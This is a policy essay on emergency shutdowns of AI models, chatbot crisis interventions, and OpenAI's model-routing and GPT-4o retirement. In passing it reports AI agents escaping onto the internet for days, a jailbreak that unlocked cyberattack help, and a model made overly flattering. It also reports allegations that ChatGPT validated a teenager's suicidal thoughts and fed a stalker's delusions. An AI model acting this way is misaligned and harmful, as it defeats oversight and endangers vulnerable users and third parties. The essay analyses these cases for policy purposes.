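The first worry is that officials will use the power against companies they dislike. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers, though Jassy had raised concerns about all of them. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order.

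Other facts weigh against a grudge as the motive. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. OpenAI faced restraint too. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of government-approved partners. The evidence fits both a grudge and honest alarm about a new kind of model. Without a published standard, outsiders couldn't tell which it was, including competitors wondering whether they would be next. Bove observes that this uncertainty hung over Anthropic's plans to go public.

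Critics also fear for free speech. People use language models to write, research and argue, so an official who shuts one down to stop a dangerous use can also block a good deal of lawful expression. Adam Thierer, who objects to the Lieu–Moran bill on other grounds too, told Reason that such a switch over any communications technology is "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused. His concern has some precedent. A 2010 proposal for an American "internet kill switch" failed partly because of this fear, and governments elsewhere do shut down the internet. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Many of those countries have weak courts, so the figure is better evidence of what officials do with an unchecked switch than of what American officials would do.

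Shutdowns also harm people who rely on the service. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the June restrictions, and Axios reports that losing the models hampered allied countries' cyber defences. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* adds that attackers could turn to other models. In a simulated attack run by Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and an earlier version of Mythos in three, though those numbers are too small to rank the two models. But defenders who lose Fable 5 can also switch to GPT-5.5, which weakens the complaint about dependence. A shutdown most hurts those who can't switch quickly, such as a hospital that has built one model into its scheduling.

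In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who would use the kill switches that lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off, and when. They also cite a poll taken after the summer's incidents in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. Public alarm makes it easier to pass an emergency law, including one without limits.

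### How other laws limit urgent action

American workplace inspectors cannot close a dangerous workplace themselves. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an inspector who finds an imminent danger warns the employer and the workers, and recommends that the Labor Department go to a federal court. The judge can order a halt before hearing from the employer, but that first order lapses after five days at most. If the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily refuses to go to court, a worker at risk can sue to make the Secretary act.

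Mining law gives inspectors more power. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out of the affected area immediately, without going to a judge first, because an explosion may happen before a judge could rule. The order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger has gone.

The Clean Air Act falls in between. If pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment", the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally has to sue. If a lawsuit would be too slow, the agency can issue an order itself, after trying to confirm that its information is correct. The order expires after sixty days unless the EPA sues. If it sues in time, the order lasts another fourteen days, or longer if the court agrees. In May 2021 the agency used this power to keep the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands shut after it sprayed oil droplets over nearby homes. The government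 sued in July, just before the sixty days ran out. Until 1990 the sixty-day limit was only twenty-four hours, so the current law is already a compromise in the agency's favour.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was a faster and more open-ended stop. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Faulty flight-control software played a part in both accidents. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first saw no basis for a grounding, but issued an emergency order on 13 March after wreckage and improved satellite data showed similarities between the two flights. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their destinations, which kept the stop itself from becoming a hazard.

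The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for twenty months. Before lifting the order, it published its proposed repairs for public comment, then required new software and extra pilot training. If the order had expired automatically after sixty days, the aircraft could have returned to service while they were just as dangerous. The public could still see what the agency wanted fixed before it would end the grounding.

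The case also shows that waiting too long for evidence can kill people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about fifteen more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots and waited for Boeing to change the software. Grounding the aircraft then would probably have saved the 157 people who died in the second crash, though critics would have called it an overreaction.

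### Whether emergency powers end when they should

An expiry date helps only if someone has to justify the renewal to somebody else. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which the president can do without anyone's consent. Jimmy Carter declared one over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than forty years after the hostages came home. By the early 2020s, about forty such emergencies were in force.

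Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled out that type of vote in 1983, so a resolution ending an emergency now needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency over the border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions.

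Most of these declarations support economic sanctions, which governments often mean to keep for years, so the count exaggerates how often powers declared for a real emergency lasted longer than intended. But one is uncomfortably close to the June case. When the old export-control statute lapsed in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep its regulations in force. Congress did not pass the replacement until 2018, and that is the law Lutnick used against Anthropic.

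Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a stricter design for responding to terrorist attacks in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The president could act alone for a week or two, until Congress had time to meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Further two-month extensions would need 60 per cent of the vote, then 70 per cent, then 80 per cent for each one after that. Ackerman calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator".

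If each extension of an emergency requires a larger majority than the last, a governing party soon needs votes from its opponents. In a Senate split 56 to 44, leaving aside the filibuster, the larger party could approve the first extension alone. It would need four votes from the other side for the second, 14 for the third and 24 for each one after that. The government could then extend its powers only while enough of the opposition still believed there was an emergency.

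Ackerman's scheme suits a danger that fades, as the panic after an attack usually does, much better than it suits a defective model. A model that can help amateurs build a biological weapon can still do so eight months later, and 21 senators could put it back online. Congress also would not want to vote every two months on each suspended product. The Clean Air Act handles persistent dangers better, because it requires the agency to move from its own emergency order to an ordinary court case.

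Some evidence suggests that loose emergency powers do not help in a crisis. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored national constitutions on matters such as who may declare an emergency, who must approve it, and what extra powers the government gets. Their later paper, *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), examined natural disasters. The easier a constitution made it to declare an emergency, the more basic human rights suffered after a disaster. For disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency.

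Bjørnskov and Voigt did not expect this result. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. It is also possible that governments which handle disasters badly tend to give themselves broad powers, and a comparison between countries can't fully rule this out. A national emergency is also far larger than an order against one model. Still, anyone who claims that fewer limits mean fewer deaths would need to explain the result.

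### Safeguards, and the time they take

The California recommendations and Perez's proposals for emergency orders already include some of these limits. The June case suggests in more detail how they might work.

*Stated evidence* needs a common scale. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft one for jailbreaks. It measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The companies shouldn't be the only ones writing a scale that the government uses to judge them. But if an official had been required to apply the first measure on 12 June, they would have had to compare Fable 5 with the models already on sale. The government could publish its reasons without revealing the jailbreak by showing the details to the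 company and a judge in confidence.

The narrowest measure in June might have been to send every cybersecurity request to a weaker model until Anthropic had a fix. Fable 5 already did this with requests that its classifiers blocked. If Sacks's account is right, though, the government offered a narrower choice when it asked Anthropic to fix the flaw, but the company refused. A rule should therefore let officials impose the narrow measure, and move to a full shutdown only if the company refuses or the measure fails.

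*Rapid review* has a precedent in speech law. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor who wants to ban a film must promptly go to court and prove the case there. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output, but Congress could adopt the same procedure for shutdown orders without waiting for them to decide. The government would then have to prove its case, and the developer would get a judge's decision within days.

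*Compensation* is more contentious. Ackerman wanted the state to pay innocent people whom it detained in an emergency, and the same reasoning could apply to a company that loses weeks of revenue because of a danger that didn't exist. But paying every company would reward careless ones and make officials reluctant to order warranted stops. American farm policy offers a possible compromise. When the Department of Agriculture orders a farmer to destroy birds because of avian flu, it pays for them, partly so that farmers report outbreaks early. Since December 2024 it has required farms with an earlier outbreak to pass a biosecurity audit before they can claim again. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that promptly reported its own jailbreak could have a better claim than one that hid it.

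Officials may not know what repairs are possible when they order a shutdown, so they could have three days afterward to set *restoration criteria*. These would state what the company must show, and to whom.

The obvious reply is that all this takes time. In July, OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet for four days, as the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) stresses, and a hearing could have made that longer. Take again the invented developer with a 2 per cent chance of disaster, where a week's expected damage was $100 million and a week's shutdown cost $60 million. If the risk is spread evenly, waiting two days for a hearing means:

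expected damage while waiting = 100 × 2/7 ≈ $29 million

cost of a two-day shutdown = 60 × 2/7 ≈ $17 million

So the government should stop the model first and hold the hearing afterwards. But there is a 98 per cent chance that the danger never materialises, and then the shutdown costs about $8.6 million a day for nothing. Over nineteen days, the length of the Fable 5 shutdown, that would be $163 million. A hearing on the second day that correctly found no danger would save most of that money without delaying the shutdown.

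Like this hearing, most of the safeguards take effect after the model is off, including expiry, review, compensation and restoration criteria. Writing out reasons takes about an hour, and in June officials had spent far longer than that arguing with Anthropic. Delaying a shutdown for a hearing could cause deaths. So could the Lieu–Moran bill's requirement that the Secretary of Homeland Security first consult two other officials, if they are asleep or abroad. Congress could let the Secretary proceed if neither answers within an hour, and require a written explanation by the next morning.

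## The case for stepping in to protect users

A company that runs a chatbot can intervene in one person's conversation, often to protect that person, without shutting the model down for everyone. It may show her a crisis line number, alert her parents or lock her account, and she may not want any of this. Supporters argue that a person in crisis, a child, or someone losing touch with reality may not be choosing freely, and that the company can sometimes see the danger when nobody else can.

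### Choices that may not be free

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill opposed nearly all interference with adults for their own good. But he would let a passer-by seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once the man knows the bridge may collapse, Mill would let him decide. He made exceptions for children, delirious people, and anyone too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

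Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, developed this idea into what he called soft paternalism. On his view, the state may stop someone from harming herself if her choice is largely involuntary, or may delay her briefly to find out whether it is. The state can do this without deciding that her values are mistaken.

Suicidal crises often fit this description. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden reported that, of 515 people whom police in California had stopped from killing themselves, about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes decades later. People whom the police reach in time may be more ambivalent than others, but the figure suggests that for many of them the wish to die passed. A short delay does little harm even if the doubt about someone's choice proves unfounded, while death removes any chance to reconsider.

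The same reasoning limits what the company may do. If a calm adult with a terminal illness asks about the law on assisted dying, a soft paternalist might want the chatbot to check how she is, but would have no grounds for cutting her off. Cutting her off would be hard paternalism, which overrides an informed, voluntary choice.

The company may be the only witness to a conversation with a chatbot at night, whereas more than a dozen people passed the man on the escalator at Davis station. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports one family's claim that at about 2:10 one morning in March, their son asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted nobody. He died 23 days later. His mother said she had been asleep in the same house. If these allegations are true, OpenAI had information that would have let his parents act.

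The company also differs from a bystander because its own product supplies half the conversation. If a chatbot keeps agreeing with a man who believes his neighbours are poisoning him, the company can change the replies simply to avoid making him worse. Changing the replies needs less justification than sending the police to his door, because it doesn't restrict anything else he does.

### Danger to someone else

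If a user threatens another person, the company can step in without showing that his choice was involuntary, because he has no right to carry out the threat even if he has thought it over carefully. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked until a further hearing on 6 May. The lock was to protect his former girlfriend, whether or not it also helped him. She alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

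Locking a stalker's account takes away a tool he might use against somebody, but the same measure may cut a suicidal user off from the only place where she has talked about how she feels. The lock won't make her any safer unless another person takes over.

### What companies do now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, each use some of the measures below, though not always in this order.

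| Measure | What prompts it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Signs of self-harm, or of a user's being under age | A classifier, at a threshold the company sets |
| Supportive reply with a crisis line | A worrying message | The model, or software that displays a banner |
| Switch to another model | Signs of acute distress | Automatic routing software |
| Break reminder | A long session | A timer; the user may carry on |
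| Parental limits | A parent's wishes | The parent |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | A serious risk of self-harm | The company's reviewers |
| Call to the emergency services | An imminent threat to life | The company's reviewers |
| Age limit | A stated or estimated age | Software or staff, sometimes after an identity check |
| Suspension | A breach of the rules, or danger to others | The company |

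The mildest responses are automatic. In December 2025 Anthropic described a classifier on its Claude app that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm and displays a banner with local crisis services. Claude is also trained to respond with care and suggest human help. *Claude's Constitution* says the model should direct users to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if a business that builds a product on Claude instructs it otherwise. Some Claude models can end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, but Anthropic has told them not to when the user may be in immediate danger.

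In *Helping people when they need it most*, an August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. This is a weakness of relying on the model's own replies, and a separate classifier doesn't have to share it. The following month, OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to a slower model that reasons before answering, and some users resented the switch. ChatGPT also suggests a break during long sessions, and Character.AI introduced a similar reminder after an hour.

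OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let parents link their account to their teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and turn off features such as memory. If the software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. Character.AI's parental reports show how much time a teenager spends on the platform and with which characters, but leave out the conversations.

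OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an alert that adult users can set up in advance. The user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the system later detects a serious danger of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify her contact and suggests ways she could start a conversation with them herself. A small team reviews the case. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a brief message by email, text or in-app notification.

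Calling the authorities is the most contentious of these steps. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. A few weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if a user under 18 was suicidal, OpenAI would try to reach the user's parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities when harm was imminent.

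Age limits avoid some of these decisions by keeping children out. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults, and disables an account if staff confirm that a minor is using it. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025. OpenAI allows teenagers but estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and gives the more restricted teenage version to anyone whose age it is unsure about. An adult misclassified as a teenager can prove her age, but has to hand over more personal information to do so.

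### Why the milder measures come first

The number of false alarms explains much of this arrangement. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of these users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else (both figures are invented). In a million users, it would flag

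1,500 × 0.9 = 1,350 people who showed such signs

998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 people who did not

so only about 12 per cent of its flags would be correct. That is good enough for showing someone a telephone number she can ignore. It would be a terrible basis for calling the police.

Human reviewers can prevent many of the wrongful interventions, but reviewing cases takes time. At five minutes a case, the 11,335 flags would take about 945 hours a week, or 24 full-time reviewers. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time of OpenAI's estimate, so reviewing flags at the same rate for all of them would take about 19,000 reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so its reviewers presumably see only the most alarming cases. A higher threshold for review makes the work manageable but misses some people in real danger.

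### Thirteen statutes that don't require a stop

Perez counts thirteen statutes on conversational AI and companion chatbots that twelve American states passed within eighteen months: two in Maine and one each in California, Utah, Washington, Oregon, Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa, Georgia, Connecticut, Tennessee and New York. A companion chatbot is usually defined as one that can meet social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. All thirteen require the operator to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also forbid the chatbot from discouraging breaks, but none of the statutes requires the operator to end the conversation.

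California's SB 243 requires operators to publish their crisis procedure and report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without identifying anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The count will show how often the chatbot displayed a crisis line, but not whether anybody called it.

A newer California statute, Adam's Law, goes further for children. Governor Newsom approved it in September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must do at least one of two things: alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's and tell the child that it is doing so, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. An operator could therefore comply by always choosing the crisis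 line, without telling a parent before any harm occurs. Once it knows that the child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, however, it must notify a parent if practicable.

Adam's Law also limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent may change these limits. From July 2027, California will require chatbots to stop talking to a child who has reached her time limit, but not to a child who has just threatened to kill herself. This makes some sense, because a suicidal child may need someone to keep her talking until help arrives.

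### The PAUSE Act

Another California bill, AB 1988, would have stopped the conversation in a crisis. Assembly member Gail Pellerin introduced it in February 2026 as the PAUSE Act. Under the amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), the trigger is a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The operator would have to judge this from context, not keywords alone, so a novelist's question about a character's suicide would not necessarily count.

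After the first such statement, the chatbot would acknowledge the user's distress, display a crisis line, and warn that a second statement within 72 hours would trigger a pause. After a second, it would immediately stop its ordinary replies and show only supportive messages and ways to reach human help. The pause would last until a human moderator had reviewed the statement in context and decided what to do under the company's published policy. The moderator would have to record the reasons for that decision. The company could not describe the pause as a punishment or tell the user how great a risk she was.

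An earlier version set a twenty-minute pause. The April amendment replaced that fixed period with review by a human moderator, but it set no deadline and did not require the moderator to have clinical training. If a user triggered the pause at midnight and few staff were working, she might still be waiting in the morning. A rule could keep the review and require the company to finish it within, say, half an hour.

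The bill's findings cited crisis-counselling research to support interrupting a person's repeated dark thoughts, but unlike a counsellor who suggests a pause, a chatbot that goes silent does not stay with the person. The bill applied the same pause to threats against other people, where silence does not warn the person in danger. It left further steps, such as notifying someone, to each company's policy.

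The Assembly passed the bill, but three Senate committee hearings in June were cancelled at Pellerin's request, and it did not become law.

### China's rules on human-like AI

In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules that resembled the PAUSE Act, except that a member of staff would take over the conversation if a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm. The company would then also contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

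The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Perez, they require a company to let users leave promptly on request and to tell them before it closes a service. A company that discovers a major security threat in its service must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and keep the records. Violations that harm people's lives or health can bring fines of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $14,000 to $28,000), which would matter little to a large company. Regulators can also impose a much more serious penalty by ordering a company that refuses to correct a violation to stop providing the service.

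The duty to let users leave protects them from pressure to stay, which crisis measures do not address. A companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely user to stay also interferes with her choice, and the company benefits.

### Raine v. OpenAI

No American statute settles whether a company must do more than refer a suicidal user to help. *Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known case that might settle it. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). The project's lawyers represent the family together with the firm Edelson.

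The complaint relies heavily on what OpenAI could see. It alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that nobody ended the conversations or told his parents. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the suit also alleges OpenAI blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. In an amended complaint, the Raines also alleged that in 2024 OpenAI had told its model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users raised the subject.

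OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, it said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and by getting around its safeguards. The repeated referrals help OpenAI show that it didn't ignore him, but they also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly recognised the danger and that repeating the referral wasn't enough, which is the situation the PAUSE Act was meant for.

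California courts have been reluctant to require people to prevent a suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's supreme court held that church counsellors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal man to a psychiatrist. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeal court refused to extend therapists' duty to protect third parties to warning a suicidal patient's parents. The Raines can partly avoid these precedents because they are suing for strict product liability as well as negligence and wrongful death. They can argue that OpenAI sold a defective product and that a safe one would have ended the conversation. If a court agreed, companies would have a strong reason to end dangerous conversations even without a statute.

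That could take years. In January 2026 a judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected at least 50. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the judge was then still planning how the litigation should proceed.

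Eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

### The objection from privacy

A company has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few users in danger. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, sometimes because they don't want another person to know. In the example above, the scan would mistakenly flag nearly 10,000 people in every million, and a stranger might read what some of them wrote.

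OpenAI responds by limiting who sees what. Software scans conversations, trained staff review only those it flags, and the trusted contact receives a deliberately limited notice. Altman has argued that conversations with AI deserve protection like that given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for dangers such as a threat to someone's life. Doctors also break confidentiality in some emergencies, but the law and their profession restrict when they may do so, while a chatbot company largely sets its own threshold and can change it. The comparison would be more convincing if companies published how many conversations their staff read and how often the alarms were false, and barred any other use of what reviewers saw.

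For adults, the trusted contact largely answers the objection that intervention is paternalistic, because the user requests the alert herself while she is calm. It does not protect someone who has nobody to name or who never opens the settings.

Children usually don't get that choice, and an alert can endanger them. A boy may be suicidal because his father abuses him. Adam's Law excuses the company from notifying a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, but a reviewer with a few flagged messages may be unable to tell whether it would. When the messages leave that in doubt, the direct line to a crisis counsellor is safer, since the counsellor can ask the boy whether he would be in danger if his parents were told.

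## The case for leaving the decision to the user

Suppose a 40-year-old woman talks to a chatbot every night about her divorce, and the company's software flags her as at risk. She is sober and well informed, and she wants the company to leave her alone. Opponents of paternalism hold that the company may warn her, argue with her and offer her help, but she should decide whether to continue.

### Whose choice it is

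Mill's opposition to such interference rests on his *harm principle*, which allows society to coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. His reasons were partly practical. The woman knows her own life better than anyone else and has more at stake in it, while outsiders rely on general assumptions that may not fit her. A classifier has the same weakness, because it compares her sentences with other people's and has no information about the friend who phones her every morning.

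In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg compares a competent adult's authority over her own life to a country's sovereignty over its territory, which it keeps even when it governs badly. His argument therefore doesn't depend on her being the best judge of her own interests. It depends on whether the choice is really hers. Threats, manipulation, false beliefs and passing conditions such as exhaustion or drunkenness all make a choice less voluntary. Hardly any choice is entirely free of them, so Feinberg asks whether it is voluntary enough, and he requires a choice to be more voluntary when the harm is grave or hard to undo.

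In one of Feinberg's examples, a patient asks for a drug that his doctor says will harm him. If the patient insists that the drug is harmless, he is wrong about the facts, and refusing him doesn't override what he really wants. If he wants the drug because it will harm him, somebody should check his state of mind. But if he understands the danger and accepts it for the pleasure, Feinberg would leave the choice to him. Similarly, a woman who spends her evenings talking to a chatbot might believe that the chatbot is a person who suffers when she logs off, and then the company should correct her. If she knows that it is software and still prefers it to an evening alone, the company should leave the choice to her. A strange choice can be a reason to ask questions, but it isn't proof of incompetence by itself. If it were, anyone who disagreed with the doctor would lose the right to decide.

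None of this entitles her to a particular product. Mill was writing about the law and the pressure of public opinion, and a company that stops selling a product coerces nobody. Her complaint against the company needs a different argument, about power. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her affairs at will, even if they never do, as with a slave whose master is kind.

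A chatbot provider can change the model behind a familiar name overnight, and people who have built their work around it find out from the results. This can happen without bad intentions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 the company accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting, which controls how long one of its models reasons before answering. It restored the setting 25 days later. Pettit's comparison is strained because a customer, unlike a slave, can leave, but cancelling her subscription helps only if she can find an equivalent elsewhere.

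### The dispute over GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users liked its warmth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update after four days because it had made the model too flattering.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A spokesperson said GPT-5 would replace the other models "so users don't have to pick depending on each task", according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint he saw about the launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the day after the launch that some users would get GPT-4o back. All paying users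 soon had it again, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. He also said ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would switch some conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a slower model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Late that month, users noticed that other models were answering messages they had sent to GPT-4o. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user who publishes as lex-au, traced some of the replies to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. According to this account, which nobody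 reviewed before publication, harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona also triggered the switch.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics" (Willison, 2025), a much wider category than acute distress. The router switched models for single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that subscribers could not turn the router off and quotes one who called the menu of models "basically UI theater". On 3 October OpenAI began sending rerouted messages to a faster version of GPT-5, but users still had to ask which model had replied.

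Later that month Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users fifteen days' notice. It explained that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's share among users who had access to it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those with access.

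The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. The announcement did not mention this reason. If the report is accurate, users who asked why they were losing the model got an incomplete answer.

Some users found partial substitutes. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model for themselves. OpenAI also kept an older GPT-4o for programmers, but Wu notes that on 17 February it removed the version that tracked ChatGPT's, and that it never published a snapshot of that version. The model these users knew was therefore unavailable even to those with the skill to use GPT-4o outside ChatGPT.

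### The switch and the silence

Users complained that the router sent some messages to a more careful model without clearly telling them, and that it switched models at all. A line under the reply naming the model might settle the first complaint. The second requires a way to turn the router off, because a subscriber who chose GPT-4o and wanted its answer would object however clearly OpenAI told her.

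OpenAI had described the router in a blog post weeks earlier, so it wasn't wholly secretive. But the post was about acute distress, and a user who has just sent a message about her mother's birthday can't learn from it what happened to that message. The promise to name the model when asked helps only people who already suspect a switch.

A company may have good reason to send a message about suicide to a more careful model, but that reason seldom justifies hiding the switch from the user. The company could argue that telling someone she has been flagged as distressed would shame her or teach her which words to avoid. A neutral label with the model's name, linked to a general explanation, would avoid most of the shame. It would reveal a little about what triggers the switch, but users were already working that out by experiment.

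Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026, and found explicit demands in 27,560 of them, some making more than one. In about 46 per cent of those 27,560 posts, users demanded accountability, such as disclosure, explanations and a response to their concerns, and in 42 per cent they wanted access kept or restored. They opposed interventions in the model's behaviour in about 21 per cent, wanted more control over which model they used in 20 per cent, and wanted a fairer transition in 12 per cent. They asked for compensation or similar redress in only about 1 per cent.

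These shares are rough. A smaller OpenAI model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked its reliability on users' reasons but not on their demands. The accountability category also covers more than secrecy. Still, demands for information and a response were at least as common among these protesters as demands for the model itself.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or similar tasks. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7 per cent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. There was no clear difference in expressions of grief. Lai suggests that taking away the choice turned private disappointment into a collective protest. The link may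 partly reflect vocabulary, since words like "forced" are already close to the language of rights. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's own hashtag, so we can't tell from them how many ChatGPT users agreed.

### What a rule would owe the user

OpenAI accepts much of this in principle. Its January announcement endorsed "treating adults like adults". The company also revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in October 2026, and human agency is now one of the five values in it, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A rule that put the principle into practice might look like this (the details are invented):

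| The user gets | When the company reroutes messages | When it retires a model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A line under each reply names the model that wrote it | An email and a message in the app give the date |
| Reasons | A link explains which subjects cause a switch | The announcement gives every main reason, including safety |
| A setting | Adults can turn off switching for ordinary emotional subjects | Users can keep the old model until the final day |
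| Appeal to a person | Staff review a suspended account or a disputed age | Staff consider requests for more time |
| Export | Conversations and saved instructions, in a format other services can read | The same, for some months after the final day |
| Warning | Thirty days before the list of subjects grows | Ninety days, or less if the company states a danger |

The setting is the most contentious of these. A strict anti-paternalist would let an adult turn off all switching after reading a plain explanation. Feinberg's sliding standard supports something in between, because a message about sadness over a divorce is very different from one that describes a plan to die that night. The user's setting could apply to the first kind of message, while the company decides whether to switch for the second.

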